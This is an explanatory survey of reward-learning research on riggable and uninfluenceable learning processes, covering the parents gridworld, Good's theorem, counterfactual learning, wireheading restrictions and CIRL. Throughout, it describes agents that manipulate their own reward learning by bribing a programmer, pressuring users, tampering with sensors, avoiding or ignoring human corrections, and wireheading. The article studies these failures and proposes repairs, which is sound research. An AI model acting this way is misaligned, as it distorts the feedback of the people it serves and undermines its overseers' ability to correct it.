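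The child choosing a career can make the same mistake. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that both reward functions now give a penalty of 1 for asking the mother.

| The child asks | Banker function | Doctor function | Score by the function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother because a reward of 9 is higher than a reward of 1. But asking the father would have earned 1 more under both the banker and doctor functions. For the same reason, the child would accept any penalty below 9 for asking the mother.

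We can tell that the child has chosen badly without knowing which career is right. When an agent bribes its programmer, though, we can't say how much harm the bribe did unless we know what the programmer really wanted.

### Which learning processes allow the sacrifice

An agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows the policy with the highest value. Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction.

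1. Suppose the best policy, π′, sacrifices reward with certainty to π. Under each candidate R, there is a gap between the best result of π′ and the worst result of π, so we can pick a threshold g(R) inside the gap.
2. We can pick these thresholds so that they average in the same way as the reward functions. The threshold for ½R₁ + ½R₂ is then ½g(R₁) + ½g(R₂), and it still separates the results of the two policies.
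3. Every run under π scores above the threshold for the expected reward function that the agent holds at the end of that run. The value of π is therefore above the threshold for the average of those functions. By the same reasoning, the value of π′ is below the threshold for its own average.
4. The process is unriggable, so both policies have the same average and the same threshold. The value of π is above it and the value of π′ is below it, so π′ was not the best policy after all.

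In the career example, we can set the thresholds at 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable and the common threshold is 5. Asking the father is worth 5.5 and asking the mother is worth 4.5, so the child asks the father and avoids the penalty. If the child knows what each parent will say, there is no common threshold. The mother's answer leads to a threshold of 9.5 and the father's to one of 0.5, so the child asks the mother despite the penalty of 1.

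Armstrong and colleagues call this result only a mild positive for unriggable processes. The chess player that swapped its reward functions and lost on purpose also had an unriggable process.

A riggable learning process does not always lead the agent to sacrifice reward. Without the penalty, the child loses no reward by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that the child avoids a sacrifice only because of the particular rewards in the example. Their theorem states that a learning process is riggable if and only if some "relabelling" makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the rule for interpreting evidence but replaces the reward functions that the agent can learn. The replacement must preserve averages, so if one function lies halfway between two others, its replacement lies halfway between theirs.

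To construct such a relabelling, take the longest history after which the agent's policy can still change the expected reward function on average. At that point there must be two actions, a and a′, that lead to different averages, R₁ and R₂. Nothing the agent does later can change either average, because we chose the longest such history. Now replace every reward function with one of this form:

- a run that continues with a scores w;
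- a run that continues with a′ scores w + 1;
- any other run scores 0.

The number w can differ between functions, but a′ is better than a by exactly 1 under all of them. If w is 1 for the replacement of R₁ and −1 for the replacement of R₂, the agent takes a, because it then expects to be using the first replacement and scores 1. If it took a′, it would expect to be using the second and would score −1 + 1 = 0.

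For the child who knows both answers, a is asking the mother and a′ is asking the father.

| The child asks | Relabelled banker function | Relabelled doctor function | Score by the function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Father | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These reward functions are contrived, since they depend only on what the agent does at one moment. The theorem does not establish how often a riggable process with ordinary rewards will lead to a sacrifice, but it does mean that a designer cannot rely on the learning rule to prevent one. Whether a sacrifice happens depends on the rewards, and a designer who already knew the rewards would have less need for an agent that learns them.

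### The two parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Some money lies just north of the start and is worth 10 under the banker function. A stethoscope lies just south and is worth 1 under the doctor function. Both functions subtract 0.1 for every turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and it treats the first answer it hears as final. Until then it gives each function a probability of one half. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

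This standard agent was compared with one that takes the answer the mother would give as correct, whether or not it asks her. The second agent uses counterfactual learning, in which the correct reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy. Here the default policy is to walk straight to the mother.

Both agents learned by Q-learning. There were 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). The agents took a random action 10% of the time and had at most ten turns per episode. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup and averaged the results. The trouble Q-learning had with the levers does not arise here, because the only reward that depends on the career comes on the last turn.

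The table shows the value of the plan each agent learned. The standard agent has two scores, one under the reward function it ends up with and one under the function that matches the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's plan | By its own function | By the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
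| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother and back, which takes four extra turns. It already knows what she will say, but its learning process counts the money at full value only if her answer is part of the history. Going straight to the money would earn 0.4 more under both reward functions, so the agent is sacrificing reward with certainty.

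When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn it 0.7. If it takes the money while still undecided, it counts the money at half value and earns a total of 4.9. But judged by the answer both parents would have given, it earns −0.1. The same fault led the cake-or-death agent to kill three people without asking. Taking the money is not a sacrifice with certainty, because it is the best plan under the banker function.

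When the four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable, and the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong thing and earns −0.3, judged by the mother's answer. It averages 2.45, about half the 4.9 it would have earned by taking the money without asking anyone. If the parents always agree, the two learning processes are the same and both agents ask the father.

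Anyone can work out these values by hand, but the experiments also show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad plans by trial and error, without being programmed to manipulate anything. They cannot show how common such plans would be in a large system. Armstrong and colleagues leave tests on standard benchmarks to later work.

Some of the results also depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would score 5.2 with four equally likely pairs, and the agent that listens to the mother would score 2.25. But the needless walk wastes 0.4 whichever career is right, and refusing to ask is a mistake whichever parent is right, because the parents agree.

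The agents learned by repeating the same episode many times, and the standard agent started each one undecided about its career. Its only information about what the mother will say is in its value estimates, which reflect what happened in earlier episodes. An agent with a good model of its parents could plan the same behaviour without practice, but the experiments did not test this.

The agents also could not change what a parent would say. They could only choose whether to ask and which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues mention a more active case, in which an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and earns reward if the user enters it correctly. The algorithm then has a reason to tell the user the password.

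### Why the agent avoids a free answer

The refusal to ask seems to conflict with a well-known result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. If the agent can make an observation e before choosing an action a, then

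Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Here EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a given the observation e. On the left, the agent looks first, then picks the best action for what it saw. On the right, it has to pick one action for all possible observations. An agent that looks can still take the action it would have taken anyway, so looking cannot make it worse off on average. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the agent sees.

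An agent that is sure of the answer should therefore gain nothing and lose nothing by asking. The standard agent on the grid doesn't behave this way. Suppose we ignore the cost of turns and write p for its belief in the banker function. The money is worth 10p and the stethoscope is worth 1 − p, so its best option is worth

φ(p) = max(10p, 1 − p)

At p = ½ the value is 5. If both parents would say "doctor", asking moves p to 0 and lowers the value to 1. If the mother would say "banker", asking her moves p to 1 and raises the value to 10. The agent already knows the answer in both cases, but it still treats hearing "doctor" as a loss of 4 and hearing "banker" as a gain of 5.

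The premise of Good's proof that fails here is that information is free. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that information is free only if it has no price and learning it leaves the agent's options and utility function unchanged. Good's proof assumes that the utility of an action depends only on the action and the state of the world. On the grid, it also depends on whether the agent has asked. When both parents would say "doctor", taking the money is worth 5 to an agent that has not asked and 0 to one that has.

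The same premise can fail even when the person choosing is being sensible. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would rather not look at a summary that names the villain because knowing the ending would spoil the novel. By contrast, asking a parent does not make pursuing money a worse choice for someone who should have been a doctor all along.

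If the parent's answer decides which career is right, asking is more like a test that changes what it measures. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he is asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it's dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check.

Skyrms also shows that Good's result needs very few assumptions about how beliefs change, as long as they obey conservation of expected evidence. The rest of the proof relies on φ being the highest of several straight lines at each point, so its graph never rises above a line joining two of its points. The average of φ at the later beliefs is therefore at least φ at their average. If that average is still ½, asking cannot hurt. With four equally likely pairs of answers, for example, asking a parent raises the value from 5 to 5.5. When both parents would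 say "doctor", the average later belief is 0 instead of ½, so the argument does not apply.

This condition resembles the one for an unriggable process, but it covers everything relevant to the decision, including ordinary facts. That explains why the agent in Armstrong's earlier example preferred not to hear that the harder of two options was the right one. It knew in advance that listening would raise its probability of "the harder option is right" from ½ to 1.

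### Uncertainty about one's own values

Good's theorem concerns facts about the world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the idea to values, studying an agent that can pause before acting to work out its values in more detail. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. After some thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can share it in a way that suits both.

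For a single agent, the gain comes from dividing a broad option into more specific ones. Suppose an agent values "share the orange" at 5. It expects to find, after some thought, that one way of sharing is worth 8 and another is worth 2, though it does not yet know which is which. If it acts now, it may end up with either. If it thinks first, it can choose the one worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that such a pause has strictly positive expected value if it is free and two conditions hold. There must be some chance that the more specific options differ in value, and the agent's present valuation of the broad option must equal the average valuation it expects to have after thinking:

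U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

They call this equation the refinement reflection principle. An agent that satisfies it never expects an option to turn out better or worse than it now believes. The standard agent on the grid violates the principle in both directions. Before asking, it values the money at 5, but it expects to value the money at 10 after the needless question and at 0 after the question it avoids. An agent that satisfied the principle would have changed its valuation as soon as it could predict the answer.

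London and Mohseni treat the principle as a requirement of rationality, but a learning rule like the child's doesn't enforce it. Their model also leaves out experiences that change what someone wants. It describes an agent working out commitments it already has, so it supports asking a parent only if the answer clarifies what was already right.

Even an agent with balanced beliefs might not want to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that, under certain assumptions, a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off. Neth objects that the argument assumes, among other things, that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A robot designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. A robot that doubts its own updating may also sometimes have reason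 to decline free information. Such doubts would be reasonable, since exact Bayesian updating is often too hard to compute. An agent's refusal to ask therefore does not prove that its learning process is riggable.

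## Ways to remove the incentive to steer

A designer can modify a riggable learning process rather than build a new one from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactual learning, which the comparison agent on the grid used, can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

### What the agent would have learned

Suppose a designer tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change what that person wrote, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the designer instead specifies whatever function is in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can put in its own. The designer could also specify the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put in its own note, but that note is not evidence of what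 would have been there otherwise, so the process is again uninfluenceable.

Counterfactual learning applies the third version to any learning process ρ. The designer also supplies a default policy π₀, which the agent does not have to follow. For each environment μ, the agent works out which complete histories π₀ would produce and how likely each one is. It then applies ρ to those histories and averages the results:

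P(R | η, μ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | π₀, μ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The agent's actual policy does not appear in this formula. The rule η depends only on the environment, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. The agent's actual history now matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

The household robot was willing to flip a coin and treat the result as its owner's answer. Let π₀ be the policy of going to the owner and asking. A coin flip is no evidence of what the owner would have said under π₀, so the robot would still consider both answers equally likely afterwards and has no reason to flip. It does both chores instead, which serves the owner better.

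*Learning and manipulating learning* suggests the same repair for the AI that has to find the truthful guard. The AI should treat as correct the answer the truthful guard would have given if asked immediately. If it is nearly sure that this answer would have been "cake", it is already nearly sure that cake is right, so it gains nothing by stopping its investigation early or by forcing the guard to say "death".

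What the robot learns depends heavily on the default policy π₀. Take the robot with two levers and no owner. If π₀ is to stay in the middle of the floor plan, ρ gives each chore a probability of one half in every environment, and the robot never learns anything. If π₀ is to walk to the cooking lever, the robot is certain from the start that cooking is right. Both processes are uninfluenceable, but in the second case the designer has chosen the answer by choosing the default.

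Two natural defaults are to stay inactive, as if nobody had switched the agent on, and to act only to learn. An inactive agent puts no pressure on anyone, but people may never say what they want if nobody asks. A policy devoted to learning would collect more answers, but without other limits it might pressure people into giving them, and the agent would then count those answers as correct.

The agent also has to predict what would have happened under a policy it is not following. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but a user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent passes by. Two other squares let the agent alter its reward function itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner alters the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A counterfactual learner whose default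 policy is to go to the user and stay there predicts the correction the user would have made and collects only diamonds. It can do this because it has already explored the grid and knows how the user responds.

Everitt and colleagues compare counterfactual learning with "direct learning", in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to the person's intended reward function. Nobody can observe that function, so the agent cannot learn from data how it relates to the person's feedback, and the designer has to supply a choice model. The Boltzmann-rational model is one option, but it does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. Counterfactual learning replaces the choice model with a prediction of the feedback the person would have given under the default policy. The agent can learn the mechanisms behind people's feedback by observation if they are stable and would work the same way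 under that policy. This advantage weakens as the default policy moves away from anything the agent has seen. For example, a robot that has run a household for ten years has little evidence about how its owner would have lived without it.

Both designs can require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues call both "uninfluenceable", meaning that the expected result of the process is the same whatever the agent does. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable". Both designs also meet Armstrong and colleagues' stricter definition of "uninfluenceable".

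### A compensating reward for each action

The 2020 paper has an appendix with a different repair, which leaves the agent's evidence alone and adjusts the rewards. It again starts from a learning process ρ, a default policy π₀ and the prior ξ. Let e(h) be the average reward function that ρ would lead to if the agent followed π₀ from history h onwards, and let e′(h) be the corrected average, with e′(h₀) = e(h₀). Each time the agent takes an action a, it calculates

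T(hₘa) = e′(hₘ) − Σ_o P(o | hₘa, ξ) · e(hₘao)

This is the gap between the average the agent ought to keep and the average that ρ would give it after that action. T is a difference between reward functions, so it is a reward function too. The agent adds it to whatever ρ would have it learn:

e′(hₘao) = e(hₘao) + T(hₘa)

Averaging the second equation over the observations gives e′(hₘ), whichever action the agent took. The corrected averages are therefore a martingale, and the corrected process is unriggable.

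The appendix works through a case with a single step, which we can restate in terms of the household robot. The robot can pull a lever that sets its reward function to cooking, R_C, or it can ask its owner, who is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash". Let the default be to pull the lever, so the average that the robot ought to keep is R_C. Asking would give it an average of ½R_C + ½R_W, where R_W is the washing function. The compensation for asking is therefore

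T(ask) = R_C − (½R_C + ½R_W) = ½R_C − ½R_W

If the owner says "cook", the robot adds ½R_C − ½R_W to R_C and gets 3/2 R_C − ½R_W. If the owner says "wash", it adds the same amount to R_W and gets ½R_C + ½R_W. The average of the two results is R_C, as it should be.

The table gives the robot's expected reward function under both repairs and both defaults, assuming that pulling the lever reveals nothing about the owner.

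| Default policy | What happens | Counterfactual learning | Compensating reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | Robot pulls the lever | R_C | R_C |
| Pull the lever | Owner says "cook" | R_C | 3/2 R_C − 1/2 R_W |
| Pull the lever | Owner says "wash" | R_C | ½R_C + ½R_W |
| Ask the owner | Robot pulls the lever | ½R_C + ½R_W | ½R_C + ½R_W |
| Ask the owner | Owner says "cook" | R_C | R_C |
| Ask the owner | Owner says "wash" | R_W | R_W |

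With the sensible default of asking the owner, the two repairs agree. With the lever as the default, counterfactual learning makes the robot ignore its owner, and the compensating reward makes it respond strangely. After hearing "cook", it values the pizzas at 1.5 points and loses a quarter of a point for washing the mud, although neither candidate penalises washing. After hearing "wash", it still values the pizzas twice as much as the mud. The corrected reward functions are always weighted sums of the candidates. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative, as in the proof that every unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one.

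The corrected process produces these odd functions, but it needs only the predictions the agent already makes from its prior, not knowledge of what would have happened in its actual environment. Its guarantee is also weaker. The agent will never sacrifice reward with certainty, but it may still manipulate its learning in ways that leave the average unchanged. In the chess game, swapping the reward functions did not affect the average, so the compensation is zero and the agent still makes the swap. Counterfactual learning with a default of not swapping removes the problem, because if the coin lands heads, white is the right side to reward whether or not the agent made the swap.

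### Restricting the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keep the learning rule unchanged and limit what the agent may do. Their agent learns from a reward signal, a number indicating how satisfied a person is, rather than from choices. A capable enough chess program could raise this number by altering its sensor to register a win every time, which is called wireheading. Their agent instead treats the number as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which scores states of the world.

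The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s, and then receives one signal r. The state includes the condition of the sensor. If the sensor is intact, r equals u(s). The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B predicts what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving signal r there, after any tampering.
- C interprets the signal as if the sensor were honest. C(u) is the prior over utility functions, and C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the functions that give state s a score of r.

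After receiving the signal, the agent discards every utility function that disagrees with it and rescales the rest, which gives C(u | s, r). It scores an action by the utility function it will then believe in, as Dewey's value learner does:

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_r B(r | s) · Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Without a further restriction, this agent is no better than the ordinary one. Every function that survives the signal r gives the state a score of exactly r, so the last sum is equal to r and the formula becomes

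V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_r B(r | s) · r

This is the expected reward signal, which an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only "consistency-preserving" actions. An action a is consistency-preserving if, for every state s that it might lead to and every signal r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent may act only where it expects the signals that an uncorrupted sensor would give. If it jams the sensor at 1, B gives that signal a probability close to 1, while C gives it only the total probability of the reward functions that score the state at 1.

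With this restriction, the agent's average later belief in any utility function is its present belief:

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) · Σ_r C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The first step replaces B(r | s) with C(r | s) and writes out Bayes' rule. The last step holds because the probabilities of all the signals add up to 1. Everitt and Hutter relate this to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Putting it into the formula for V(a) gives their main theorem:

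V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s)

The signal r has dropped out, so the agent values states of the world and has nothing to gain from distorted evidence.

In one example, a chess program can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores the loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it at 1. Both score the neutral position at 0. An unrestricted agent loses the game and jams its sensor at 1. Only the second function is consistent with that signal, so the agent becomes certain that losing was good and values the plan at 1. The restricted agent may not jam the sensor this way, because C gives only a 1/3 probability to a signal of 1 after a loss. Losing without jamming the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the restricted agent prefers the neutral position.

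The agent that bribed its programmer also used one model to predict what the programmer would say and another to interpret it. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, B and C assign different probabilities to what a bribed programmer will say, so the bribe is not consistency-preserving. The derivation above works for any likelihood C(r | s, u), including a choice model in which r is something the person does. Everitt and Hutter expected their method to extend to inverse reinforcement learning but left this to later work.

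Everitt and Hutter point out that if an agent simply maximised the last formula, which contains only its present beliefs, then over several steps it would have a different goal after each signal and would try to avoid learning, as the change-averse robot did. Their own agent still scores its actions by its later beliefs, and the formula follows from the limit on its actions.

They tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of every signal, or be stuck at −3 or 3, the lowest and highest possible signals. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings these all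 left the sensor accurate.

The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't test the hardest part, which is making B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter generated B from a prior over the same ten utility functions, so a matching C was bound to exist. The agent recovered it by solving a set of linear equations from two states known to be honest. With ten functions and seven possible signals, it needed at least two. In practice, the true utility function may not be among the candidates, and then there may be no C that matches B exactly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much mismatch the method can tolerate. Taken literally, the condition forbids an action if B gives some signal a probability of 0.31 and C gives it 0.30. A tolerance would allow the action, but would also let the agent shift its beliefs slightly.

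A designer could instead start with C and derive B from it, but would need a correct account of how each state distorts the signal. With that account, the designer could tell the agent to maximise the undistorted signal and would not need the restriction.

The test can also miss tampering. Suppose the two utility functions in the chess example were equally likely, and the agent reversed the sign of its signals before losing. Signals of 1 and −1 would each still have a probability of one half, so the action would pass, but the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. It would gain nothing by this, because the theorem covers a single action and the agent has no later move in which to use what it learned. The chess player that swapped its reward functions did gain, because it still had the game to play. Everitt and Hutter also left open how to extend the theorem to many steps. The designer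 also has to exclude utility functions that reward a high signal for its own sake, or give them very little weight, because they are consistent with any signal the agent receives.

### Letting people correct a running agent

All three repairs require the designer to make important decisions before the agent starts, such as what the default policy is or what a signal means. People who work with AI systems usually want to be able to change their minds later, but a learning process that can be modified while it runs is almost certainly riggable. *Rigged reward learning* gives the simplest case, a domestic robot with a switch that lets a person choose between tidying and cooking. If cooking brings more reward, the robot can set the switch to cooking or manipulate the person into doing so.

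Counterfactual learning stops the robot from gaining by steering the person, but it may also make the robot ignore them. Suppose the default is to stay switched off, and the owner shouts at the robot to stop scrubbing a wooden table with bleach. The owner would never have shouted this at a robot that was switched off, so the shout counts only as far as it helps the robot predict what the owner would have said in that case. Everitt and colleagues note that direct learning can also lead an agent to ignore an update if it judges the update uninformative. Ignoring the update is useful when the update is a mistake, but harmful when the agent misjudges it because its choice model is wrong.

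Small changes in what an agent can do may also make its learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* shows this with the program that asks a user for a password. The program is learning a fact about the user as long as it can send only one fixed message, but its process becomes riggable once it can send any message, even though the learning rule stays the same. A designer who gives an agent new abilities therefore has to check the process again. This supports a commenter's suggestion on *Learning and manipulating learning* to look for useful limits on the agent's real environment before looking for limits on its prior.

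One answer to the objection is Armstrong's earlier suggestion that a little rigging may be acceptable. The 2020 paper similarly calls for research on processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while they run. It does not say how much rigging would be acceptable, and the example of the two parents suggests one difficulty in setting a limit. If the mother is only 10 percentage points more likely than the father to say "banker", choosing her raises the child's expected reward by 0.9 points. If the banker function gave 1,000 points instead of 10, the same choice would raise it by 0.1 × (1,000 − 1) = 99.9 points. Limiting how far an agent can push its beliefs therefore does little to limit its incentive to push them, unless the rewards are limited too.

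Another approach accepts a riggable process and changes how the agent plans. In a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Rohin Shah asked whether an agent could choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update only after seeing the result. Shah thought such an agent might be safe even with a riggable process. The reply correctly noted that the estimate itself depends on the agent's actions, but whether this does harm depends on what the agent expects to happen after an update. The delivery robot also used its current beliefs, and it avoided its user because it foresaw that a correction would change where it went.

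Everitt and colleagues compare two kinds of agent in the grid with rocks and diamonds. The first maximises its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The second plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions. It expects a correction to have no effect on its plans, so it neither avoids the user nor alters its function. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world regardless of which reward function is in force. The first assumption would fail if, for example, other people could read the function and the agent wanted to convince them that it would cooperate.

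An agent that ignores future corrections has no reason to ask for them either, and it may do something now that is disastrous under a later reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose a combined design. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process and plans for the different reward functions it may discover, but it plans as if nobody will change the learning process, so it has no reason to stop people from changing it. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with a rule that always returns the current reward function, and correct that function by hand.

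The combined design avoids the objection without refuting it. The agent can still affect whether people step in, but it ignores this effect when it plans. For the same reason, it has no incentive to protect the learning process from an accident or from a stranger who wants to change it.

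## Learning reward in a game shared with the person

The repairs described so far start from a rule for learning reward, then stop the agent from gaining by steering the learning process. An assistance game has no separate learning rule. The person and the agent are two players who share a reward function that only the person knows at the start, and the agent learns about it because learning helps them both score well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and gave it the same name. A similar model from 2014 had treated the person as part of the environment. Making the person a player lets the model represent why someone might teach the agent.

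Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's goal is always to maximise the person's reward, and learning only makes it better at that. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

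### The parts of the game

The game consists of

- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of reward parameters θ, each of which picks out one candidate reward function;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ;
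- a prior over the first state and θ;
- a discount factor γ.

Chance draws the first state and θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ, which stays the same for the whole game. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards. A pair of policies has the value

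V(π_H, π_R) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | θ, π_H, π_R]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the shared rewards at each step. The optimal pair has the highest value. It is the best the two could do if they could agree on their policies before the person saw θ.

### One problem with a hidden state

When two cooperating players see different things, finding their best policies is usually extremely hard, and general algorithms can take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the reward parameter θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not.

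Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator that sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule that lists one action for each possible θ. The person takes the action listed for the real θ. The coordinator sees that action and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process with part of the state hidden. Each state is a pair (s, θ) of a world state and a reward parameter, so 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ give 1,000 states. Because the problem is a POMDP, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

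The coordinator still has many rules to choose from at every step. If the person has three actions and there are ten reward parameters, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality by using the fact that the person already has full information. The method also works for some people who do not act rationally.

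### Why the person may do better to teach

In an example from the 2016 paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour will conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples.

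| The person makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but gains 4.10. A person acting alone would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5, but in the optimal pair they do it whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The average reward rises only slightly, from 69.0 to about 69.3, because θ falls in that range only 11% of the time.

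A robot that expects an expert to act as if alone should use inverse reinforcement learning and then maximise the average reward function. But an expert who knows this should no longer act as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they are simply doing the task well.

They tested this in simulation, with an algorithm in place of the person. On a grid, the "person" steered the robot for the first half of the run, and the robot then started from a random square and acted by itself. The reward depended on how close the robot was to certain points, of which there were 3 in one condition and 10 in the other. In the expert condition, the person simply collected as much reward as possible. In the teaching condition, the person chose the path τ with the highest value of

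reward of τ − η · (distance between τ's features and the target features)²

Here the features record how near the path came to each point, and the target is the average feature values the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The number η sets how much reward the person will give up to teach the robot.

Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching path by all three measures: the reward it lost, the error in its estimate of θ, and the difference between the behaviour predicted by its estimate and by the true θ. Each improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited a second good area, so the robot learned about both. The teaching worked even though the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning throughout, which does not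 assume that the person is teaching.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish reward functions with the same best path.

Teaching can also fail if the two players understand an action differently. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a person who does not yet know which of several options gives the most reward and uses their choices purely as signals to a robot. This can lead to optimal learning, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the signals with a different rule than the person used to encode them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* found that a person who does better than another when acting alone may do worse than them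 with a robot's help, because their choices may reveal less about the rewards they have seen.

### What justifies the updating

In this game, the agent maximises expected reward under its prior and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, using the person's policy as the choice model. It therefore needs no separate rule for turning evidence into a reward function. The agent gets no reward for being certain about θ, so learning is valuable only if it improves the agent's actions. In the office example, a robot that had not watched the person would make 50 of each item, for an average value of 50. After an expert demonstration, the robot's share is worth 67.5 on average, so the demonstration adds 17.5. If the robot could only make 50 of each, the demonstration would add nothing.

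Since θ is drawn at random before the first move, this kind of learning is uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues proved that any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Researchers have long disagreed about whether that makes the agent safe.

### The dispute about rigging

Armstrong and Christiano argued about an early version of the question in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*. Armstrong imagined a delivery robot whose reward function favours home delivery if the user says "home" when asked, and office delivery otherwise. If the trip to the office takes more energy, the robot will force the user to say "home".

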